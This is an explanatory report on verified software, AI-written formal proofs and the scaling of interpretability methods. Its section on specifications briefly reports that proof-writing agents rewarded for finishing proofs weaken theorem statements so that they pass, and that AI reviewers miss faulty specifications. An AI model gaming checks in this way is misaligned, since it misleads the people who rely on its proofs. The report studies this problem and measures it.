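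AI has since made reports much easier to produce, but people still have to deal with them. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that AI scanners often raise many false alarms and that AI-generated submissions overwhelm the volunteers and staff who maintain open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz has a false-alarm rate near zero, but each real bug still needs a fix. Google now uses an AI agent, CodeMender, to write patches for some of these bugs and test that each patch stops the crash without breaking anything else. During the trial phase, Google's engineers review the patches before sending them to maintainers.

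## Building software and models so that they can be analysed

Coverity, Infer and OSS-Fuzz had to work on code that was not designed for analysis. Some of the strongest guarantees in software came from projects whose developers wrote the code to suit the analysis. Researchers have tried a similar approach with neural networks, training them to be easier to interpret.

### How seL4's designers prepared for the proof

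The seL4 team designed a new kernel for verification instead of verifying an existing one. According to the *seL4* paper, the operating-system developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that makes a function's side effects explicit. The prototype could run real programs on a hardware simulator, so the developers could try out their design. The verification team imported the same prototype into Isabelle, where it became the executable specification.

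The Haskell prototype was too slow for real use and depended on supporting software much larger than the kernel itself, so the team rewrote the kernel by hand in C. Writing the prototype first probably still saved effort. The abstract specification, the prototype and the C code together took about 2.5 person-years, while another group had spent about six person-years developing Pistachio, a kernel of the same family.

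The C code also avoids features that would complicate the proof:

- It never takes the address of a local variable, so the proof can treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory. This was the most far-reaching restriction, because C programmers often use such addresses to return large results.
- It never calls a function through a pointer, so the text of the program always shows which function will run.
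- It has no `goto` statements, and no `switch` statements in which one case runs on into the next.

Concurrency would have been harder to handle, so the designers nearly eliminated it. The verified kernel runs on one processor and switches interrupts off while it works. But some operations, such as deleting an object, can take a very long time, and a real-time system must respond to its devices sooner than that. The designers chose a few points at which the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, it abandons the operation, handles the interrupt, then starts the operation again.

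They also moved decisions out of the kernel. Ordinary programs decide how to divide up memory, and the kernel only has to carry out their requests safely. The proof has to cover how the kernel carries out those requests, but it doesn't have to show that the programs divide memory sensibly.

The verification team could ask for further changes as it worked. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable specification. About half of the changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

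### What verified software gives up in speed

The usual measure of a microkernel's speed is the time it takes to pass a message. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 needs 227 processor cycles, 10% more than the 206 needed by an unverified microkernel. seL4 reached this speed only after the team added a fast route for common messages and proved it correct.

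Their figures for other verified systems vary:

| Verified system | Speed compared with unverified software |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 and HMAC cryptographic code | Same as an old version of OpenSSL |
| CompCert | Compiled code 12% slower than GCC's at a common optimisation setting |
| FSCQ file system | 80% of the speed of a simple teaching system's |
| Quark browser | 24% overhead on ten websites |
| CertiKOS | Less than twice as slow on most benchmarks |

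Fisher and colleagues argue that verified code is not inherently slower. Programmers usually speed up software by adding special cases, and each of these needs its own proof, so verification teams stop adding them once the software is fast enough. A proof can also make software faster by showing that a run-time check is unnecessary. But in addition to any loss of speed, many verified systems lack features that their unverified competitors have.

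### Languages and platforms that reject unsuitable code

SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, turns restrictions like seL4's into rules that a tool enforces. It leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse, and programmers can add contracts for an automatic prover to check. For many years it had no pointers, but newer versions allow them under ownership rules similar to those of Rust, a general-purpose language.

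In Rust, every value has one owner, and other code can borrow it. At any time, either any number of borrowers may read the value or a single borrower may change it. The compiler rejects this program for breaking the rule:

```
let mut scores = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the list to read its first item. The third line adds an item, which may force the program to move the whole list elsewhere in memory. `first` would then point to memory the program had already freed.

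A Rust function's signature shows what it borrows, so the compiler can check functions one at a time, as in compositional analysis. The borrowing rules prevent data races, which RacerD has to search for in Java and can miss. The compiler also rejects some correct programs, including natural ways of writing a list whose items point both forwards and backwards. Programmers can get round this by marking code as `unsafe`, but they must then ensure its safety themselves.

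The Linux kernel applies a stricter policy to eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the running kernel for tasks such as filtering network traffic or measuring performance. A faulty one could crash the machine, so a verifier examines each program before it runs. The verifier follows the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values in each register, which is a form of abstract interpretation. The kernel loads the program only if the verifier can establish that it stops and uses only permitted memory. Until 2019 the verifier rejected any program that contained a loop.

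Coverity's users could ignore a report they disagreed with, but an eBPF programmer who gets a false alarm has to rewrite the program until the verifier accepts it, perhaps by adding a redundant check. The protection depends on the verifier being correct, and security researchers have exploited faults in it to take full control of a machine.

### The HACMS programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether verification could protect whole vehicles from hackers. Fisher and colleagues say such work became feasible partly because of faster processors, mature tools and better automation, including better SAT solvers.

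They also credit the decision to develop code and proof together. Anyone verifying existing software first has to work out from the code and its documentation what it is supposed to do. Developers who know they will need a proof can write down the intended properties as they go and choose designs that are easier to verify.

The programme began by giving professional security testers, known as the red team, six weeks to attack several vehicles. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took over a commercial quadcopter in flight.

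Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted language, built for the project, that generates memory-safe C code. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers proved that it was memory-safe, ignored malformed or unauthenticated messages, and eventually acted on every valid message. It still lacked some of the original's functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation between waypoints. The red team had another six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but could not break in.

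In the second phase, the quadcopter carried a computer running seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical software, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera application. This time the red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. In one test, they attacked from there during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working. Boeing set up an optionally piloted helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

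The first of these results doesn't show how much the proofs helped. The original quadcopter had no security, so adding authentication would have stopped some attacks even without verification. The tests also excluded physical access and attacks on hardware. The second result is better evidence because the attackers were already inside the computer and seL4's separation of the partitions still contained them.

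The second phase also reduced how much software needed verification. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify everything. If a verified component can confine the rest of the system, the rest can stay as it is.

### Training networks with few connections

Attempts to build readable networks predate the current work on language models. Concept bottleneck models, proposed in 2020, first predict a set of named concepts and then base their answer on them. In 2022 researchers tried an activation function, SoLU, that reduces neurons' average activity, hoping each neuron would respond to one thing. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note that low activity can hide a neuron's unrelated meanings without removing them.

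At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. A transformer's weights are the parameters that determine how strongly one unit affects another, and in an ordinary, or dense, model nearly all of them are nonzero. Gao's team trained small transformers on Python code as follows:

1. Start with a dense network and update its weights in the usual way.
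2. After each update, keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero.
3. Keep a smaller share of the weights as training proceeds, until the network reaches its target about halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. On average, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

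One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

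Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and they confirmed that the complete model makes mistakes on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a stronger level 3 test than reproducing the behaviour used to find the circuit. However, the team examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

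### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model took one month to train, an equally capable sparse one would take 8 to 83 years on the same machines.

Better software could close some of this gap, but Gao and colleagues expect much of it to remain. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so the processor must either multiply many zeros or fetch the nonzero weights one by one. A specialised chip would need extra wiring to connect any memory location to any arithmetic unit, which would leave less room for arithmetic units.

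Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability. But the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still gave that as the limit in November 2026. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* suggests there may be a feasible path to larger systems that people can understand, but calls this particular method infeasible for training readable frontier models or fully interpreting existing ones.

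In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train new models is a downside, but one the team accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team has also tried to explain existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between the two. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type. The researchers call these results preliminary.

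### How much of a sparse model people can read

A small circuit can still be the wrong explanation. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then searched for a circuit to perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

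In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also works. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model was right 81% of the time.

Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set unused units to zero, which may have contributed to the problem, while Gao's team fixed them at their averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but when Drori did so, the circuit needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

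Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, which the researchers tested on new text. In one of Gao's models, the rule was reliable for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model trained on stories and 1.5% for its dense counterpart. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description, so these models are well below level 4.

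### Larger models with fewer restrictions

Other methods restrict less of the network. Korznikov and colleagues leave the weights dense but allow only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To test readability, a language model described what a neuron responds to and then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an equally capable dense model and 50% for guessing. If *M* is the relative width of the layers and *K* the number of active neurons, prediction error across their 35 models roughly followed

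error ∝ *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 (8^0.4) times as wide to keep the error constant. That is a modest increase, but the models had only five layers and were trained on short children's stories.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues modified existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each possible attention link between two tokens an on-off gate, then trained the model to open as few gates as possible without exceeding a set prediction error. The 7-billion-parameter model kept only 0.44% of its links, while its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The method simplifies how information moves between tokens, but the calculations within each token remain dense.

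Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, is the largest language model in this report that developers trained from the start to be readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the output, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of these concepts and a remainder without human labels. Users can see how much each concept contributed to a word and can strengthen or suppress individual concepts.

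Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. However, the concept layer comes after the main transformer, so it explains how concepts lead to words but not how the transformer arrived at those concepts.

| Method | Largest model | Part made more readable | Reported cost |
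|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Individual connections | 100–1,000 times the computing |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Five layers | Neurons | Layers 2.3 times as wide for 8 times fewer active neurons |
| Draye and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Links between tokens | Error up by about 2% |
| Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Final step before the output | Scores within about 10% of similar models |

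The drawbacks are not directly comparable, but the two methods that have scaled to models with billions of parameters leave most of the network's calculations as hard to understand as before.

### Who could require readable models

Developers accepted restrictions on software mainly where failures were expensive or where someone could refuse code that broke the rules. Airbus's flight-control programs already avoided the features Astrée could not handle. Fisher and colleagues expected full correctness proofs to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance required them. They hoped military contracts would begin to require proofs, and that suppliers would then use the same skills on products such as pacemakers.

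Regulators or large customers could make similar demands of AI developers. They would have the most leverage in narrow, high-risk uses, where a smaller and more restricted model might be good enough. A developer that made a general-purpose model much less capable to make it easier to analyse would risk losing customers to competitors.

Linux can reject an eBPF program because it controls access to the kernel and has a definite test. AI developers usually control the systems their models run on, so they would have to reject their own products. A cloud provider or regulator could reject models instead, but would need a test that separates readable models from opaque ones. Circuit size alone would not work as that test, since Drori found small circuits even for a nonsense task.

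The partitions in HACMS suggest restricting only a small component that guards the rest, which would take less work than restricting the whole system. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model to match a frontier model only on an important subject, such as deception or refusal. seL4 could contain the camera application without interpreting images, because it only had to control access to memory and devices. But a component that guards against deception has to interpret the larger model's output, which may require much of that model's capability.

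The history of software verification gives only a rough idea of how much performance developers would give up for models that can be analysed. Some users accepted CompCert's 12% slowdown for its guarantee, while the developers of HACL* preferred GCC for its speed. Developers might accept the small increase in error from Draye's method on the same reasoning, especially since it works on existing models. No verified system that people adopted had a slowdown comparable to a hundredfold increase in computing.

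## Using AI to write the proofs

The designers of seL4 restricted their code because every complication would have lengthened the proof, nearly all of which people had to write by hand. Language models now do much of this work. In 2026 they wrote proofs of a million lines or more about compiled programs, including programs not designed for verification.

### Why proof writing suits language models

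A proof in a proof assistant has two parts, a statement and an argument for it. In Lean, one fact about the repaired Zune loop looks like this:

```
theorem stays_nonneg (days : Int) (h : days ≥ 366) :
    days - 366 ≥ 0 := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement: for any whole number `days`, if `days` is at least 366, then subtracting 366 leaves at least 0. The rest is the proof, a single call to `omega`, a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic. `omega` constructs a detailed argument, and Lean's proof checker, a much smaller program, checks every step. If the assumption used 365 instead of 366, the statement would be false and the checker would reject every attempted proof.

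The checker makes a language model useful for writing proofs even if the model makes mistakes. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With a checker, the model can retry each step that fails, and it needs about 1,010 attempts on average to finish the proof. A model that got each step right only 10% of the time would need about 10,000 attempts, but the finished proof would be just as reliable.

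In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) used this argument to forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He wrote that it does no harm if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects it and forces the model to try again. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, the proofs therefore cost more than the bugs they would prevent. In December 2025 a specialist still had to guide the models, but Kleppmann thought full automation was plausible within a few years.

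Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of a person guiding an AI through proofs, described the same division of labour. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but it needed a person to manage the project.

Earlier attempts at automation relied on solvers. In the language F*, for example, an SMT solver tries to prove whatever the programmer's specification requires. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that this works in simple cases, but that a slightly harder one can keep the solver running for hours. Experienced users learn to structure their code to suit the solver's quirks.

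Langley also points out that once a statement is correct, it hardly matters what its proof contains, with two exceptions. People have to organise a proof so that they can repair it when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. Automation makes the repair problem less serious because a model can do the repairs, but it doesn't remove the memory problem.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

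In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published the largest result of this kind so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

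The project avoided most of the work of writing specifications by reusing OSS-Fuzz's tests, the small programs that feed inputs to parts of a library. The researchers converted these tests automatically into statements of roughly this form:

for every input *i* smaller than 64 MB, the program run on *i* exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a program that exits normally has had no crashes, memory errors or failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into code and expects to hold. The number of inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

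The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions. Because they cover the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler or define the meaning of C. The proofs are in Rocq and take about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report.

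The work also exposed bugs, because an attempt to prove that a program can't crash fails if it can. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a separate experiment, Claude proved a much stronger property than not crashing, namely that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

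On this report's scale, the 239 theorems are level 5 results about a narrow property, like Astrée's proofs for Airbus. A library could have this property and still return wrong answers. Each theorem also covers only the code that its fuzz test can reach, and fuzz tests can miss most of a library, as in the GStreamer case.

The guarantee also applies to only one compiled file. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. The proofs don't cover threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) or hardware faults. The bug fixes are more widely useful than the theorems, because a bug in the source code usually affects the versions for other processors too.

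### An operating system and a messaging protocol

Other teams proved stronger properties of machine code in the same months. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, slightly fewer than seL4, but its developers did not design it for verification. It runs on several processor cores and leaves interrupts on while the kernel works, two complications that seL4's designers avoided. Apart from fixing bugs, the researchers made only a few minor changes to xv6.

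One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted error messages. The proof has to cover everything that could interfere with this, including the boot code, the disk driver, the memory settings, recovery from power failures and the shell that reads the command. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, just as a loop that never ends satisfies its Hoare triple. They point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds. They have not proved that one process cannot leak data to another.

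Claude Code helped write the proofs and the intermediate specifications. The researchers laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the layers of the proof. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The project took 102 days, including building the underlying framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. If both researchers had worked all 102 days, the total would be just under seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the seL4 proof of 2009.

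*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) verified part of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. One property it proved is forward secrecy, meaning an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker obtains its keys. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification.

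The Signal proofs came to about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although the summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal.

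Leip describes early work on x86, the more complicated instruction set that most PCs use. The standard C library on Linux makes even trivial programs hard to verify because it chooses highly optimised routines to suit the processor. On the team's machine, its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent in the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used has 14 instructions and 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V. The x86 team proved a security property of a complete program, assuming the processor is the same model as theirs, but the theorem still allows the program to crash during start-up.

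### Comparing the proofs with seL4's

| Proof | Code covered | Lines of proof | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | Functional correctness of the C code |
| xv6 | 8,725 instructions, from 6,657 lines of source | 1.6 million | The kernel keeps its invariants, and commands print the right output |
| One OSS-Fuzz program | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | No crash on inputs under 64 MB |
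| Signal | One test program | 6.5 million | Messages stay secret and authentic |

seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for each line of C, while xv6 needed about 240 for each line of source code. This doesn't mean that the AI agents were a tenth as efficient. The 2009 seL4 proof stopped at the C code. The xv6 proof follows the processor through the separate stages of each instruction, and it has to allow for other cores and devices changing memory in between. AI-written proofs may also be longer than necessary, since nobody has to read them.

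For the OSS-Fuzz libraries, a ratio of proof to source code would be even more misleading. Each program contains the test and parts of the standard C library as well as the library under test, so a small library can have a very long proof. Lines of proof per machine instruction is a fairer measure, and the example in the table took about 33, compared with 183 for xv6. The lower figure is consistent with the simpler property, since showing that a program doesn't crash requires far less than showing that its output is right.

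### Specifications as the new bottleneck

Kleppmann expected that once proofs became easy to produce, specifications would become the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has happened. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. In their example, a developer at Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude restate a software kit in Lean, and obtained 16 bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise shows that the rest of the code is correct.

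A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions. If a model reads a program and rewrites it in Lean, the proof is about the rewritten version, which may leave out an error path in the original. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. The result was very close to the specification in the original paper on Etcd's underlying algorithm. It passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. In the same series of tests, models from several companies scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

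The theorem may also fail to express what people wanted. In another of their examples, researchers asked a model to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model's translation made *x* a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim has a valid proof.

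An agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken statements in this way. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second model review the statements doesn't fully solve this. In a study of AI-written program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

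Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that the effort of writing proofs used to filter out trivial theorems. When a team spent years on a proof, readers could reasonably assume that the theorem was worth proving, and other experts examined it closely. Now anyone can produce a large proof of something trivial. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they proved and what they took on trust.

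The projects of 2026 dealt with this problem in several ways, none of them complete:

- Proofs about machine code remove the risk of mistranslating the program, because they concern the file that actually runs. They still depend on a correct description of the processor and of Linux. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the RISC-V description they relied on.
- Fuzz tests supply statements that people had already written for another purpose, so the prover cannot weaken them unnoticed. But they mostly describe failures that would be wrong in any program.
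- Testing can compare a formal model with the real program. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known special cases.
- People can write or approve the important statements themselves. For Signal, that meant about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code.

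Category Labs, a blockchain developer, dealt with the translation problem by adding a second proof. Its engineers first verified a model of the rule meant to ensure that accounts can pay their fees, and later proved that the C++ function behaves like the model. They started before any code existed and found the first bug, in the design document, within a few weeks.

Errors can also remain in software that the proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

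These objections limit what each theorem means, but they don't show that the effort is wasted. A specification is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking the specification takes much less work than writing the proof used to. The objections are strongest for ordinary applications. Keles points out that a database has a fairly clear definition of correct behaviour, while a user interface depends on taste and what its users want.

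### Programs that are still too large

All these proofs concern small programs. Before the October results, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommended codebases of under 200,000 lines as safer targets for AI-assisted verification, but warned that even these would take substantial resources. The complete programs that AI agents had verified by November 2026 were well below that limit.

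CPython, the standard program for running Python code, is closer to the size of much commercial software, with hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large standard library. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude agents copy its functions into Lean one at a time. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about it. A function counted as finished only when a second agent had reviewed the work. By 9 November the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean and finished 4,071 functions, which Andrews and Zhang put at 16% of CPython. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

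Each of these results is about a single function, which makes it easier to prove than a result about the whole interpreter. The 180 million lines for OSS-Fuzz are a sum over many separate programs, so they don't show how the work would grow for one large program. If a million-line program needed the same ratio of proof to code as xv6, its proof would have about 240 million lines. If proof length grew with the square of the program's size, as the evidence from seL4 suggests it might, the proof would have about 36 billion lines, 200 times the OSS-Fuzz total.

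The best evidence about very large single proofs comes from mathematics. Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says this took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 per line. At that rate, 240 million lines would take about 110 billion tokens, and 36 billion lines about 17 trillion. Proofs about programs may need more or fewer tokens per line, so these figures show only how much the total depends on the growth rate.

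The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the statements and their dependencies. It stores statements separately from their proofs, so an agent can use a result without loading the argument behind it. Infer's summaries similarly let it use what it has learned about a procedure without reanalysing the code. Having many agents to write proofs therefore hasn't removed the need to divide a problem into parts. Mathematicians had already worked out a suitable division for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents followed a published version of the proof, but a large program may have no such guide.

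### Cheap labour and an exact checker

Most of the ideas behind these proofs are old. Researchers verified machine code in the 1980s, and proof checkers were reliable long before language models could use them. In one small example, a researcher at zkSecurity now has AI agents write RISC-V assembly code together with Lean proofs, following a method from a 2013 paper. The researcher had wanted to try the method for about ten years, but writing the proofs by hand had been an obstacle.

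Language models provided the labour that was missing for writing proofs, and proof checkers let people use those proofs without trusting the models. The same models still make many mistakes that people have to catch in tasks with no exact checker, such as judging whether a specification matches what people intended.

Interpretability can also use language models, which already describe neurons and individual weights and could produce millions more such descriptions. But a description can predict a network's behaviour correctly on many new examples and still be wrong about other inputs. It is an open question whether interpretability can have a checker that rejects every wrong explanation, as Lean's checker does for invalid proofs.

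## How far interpretability methods have got on large models

In 2020, the largest model in which researchers had looked for circuits was an image classifier with about 7 million parameters. By 2023, it was a language model with 70 billion, about ten thousand times as many. Researchers have since applied their methods to commercial frontier models, whose developers mostly keep the sizes secret. The strength of the results has grown far less than the size of the models.

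### Circuits traced by hand

Barez and colleagues trace the foundations of modern mechanistic interpretability to the Circuits research programme, which treated networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. The programme mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe a neuron that detects cars by combining earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. In a follow-up study, *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of a group of curve detectors by hand, based on their explanation of how the trained ones worked. The handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which is strong level 3 evidence about a small part of the network.

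Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. For the earlier sentence about Mary and John at the shop, the circuit works in three main steps:

1. One group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice.
2. A second group uses this to make later heads ignore "John".
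3. A third group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads. On its own, it kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar work on DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model more than 500 times larger, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied how Chinchilla picks a letter in multiple-choice questions and located the important components, including heads that attend to the correct answer's letter and copy it. They could only partly explain what these components represented. For ordinary questions, the heads seemed to rely partly on each answer's position in the list, but that explanation covered only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced the usual labels A to D with random letters.

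### Autoencoders on commercial models

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would automate some of this work by finding features without a person choosing a task first. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, and the autoencoder it studied most closely had 4,096 features. Larger models need far larger autoencoders, so *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* (Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a four-layer model to study how much autoencoders improve with more compute and how best to allocate it.

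A month later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described autoencoders with up to 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Other features responded to deception, bias and insecure code.

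Even 34 million features left large gaps. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with roughly a billion working features.

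### Reconstruction error as lost training compute

Another way to measure coverage is to put the autoencoder's output back into the model in place of the original activations. The model then predicts text less well, and the increase in its prediction error, or loss, reflects what the autoencoder missed. Papers often report the result as "loss recovered":

(*L*₀ − *L*ₐ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the original model's loss, *L*ₐ is its loss with the autoencoder inserted, and *L*₀ is its loss with that layer's activations all set to zero.

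This measure can make a poor autoencoder look good, because zeroing a layer destroys the model. In an example from an online discussion started by the researcher Lucius Bushnaq, a model's loss rises from 2 to 3 with the autoencoder and from 2 to 13 with the layer zeroed. The autoencoder has recovered 10/11, or 91%, of the loss, but a rise from 2 to 3 means the model is much less capable.

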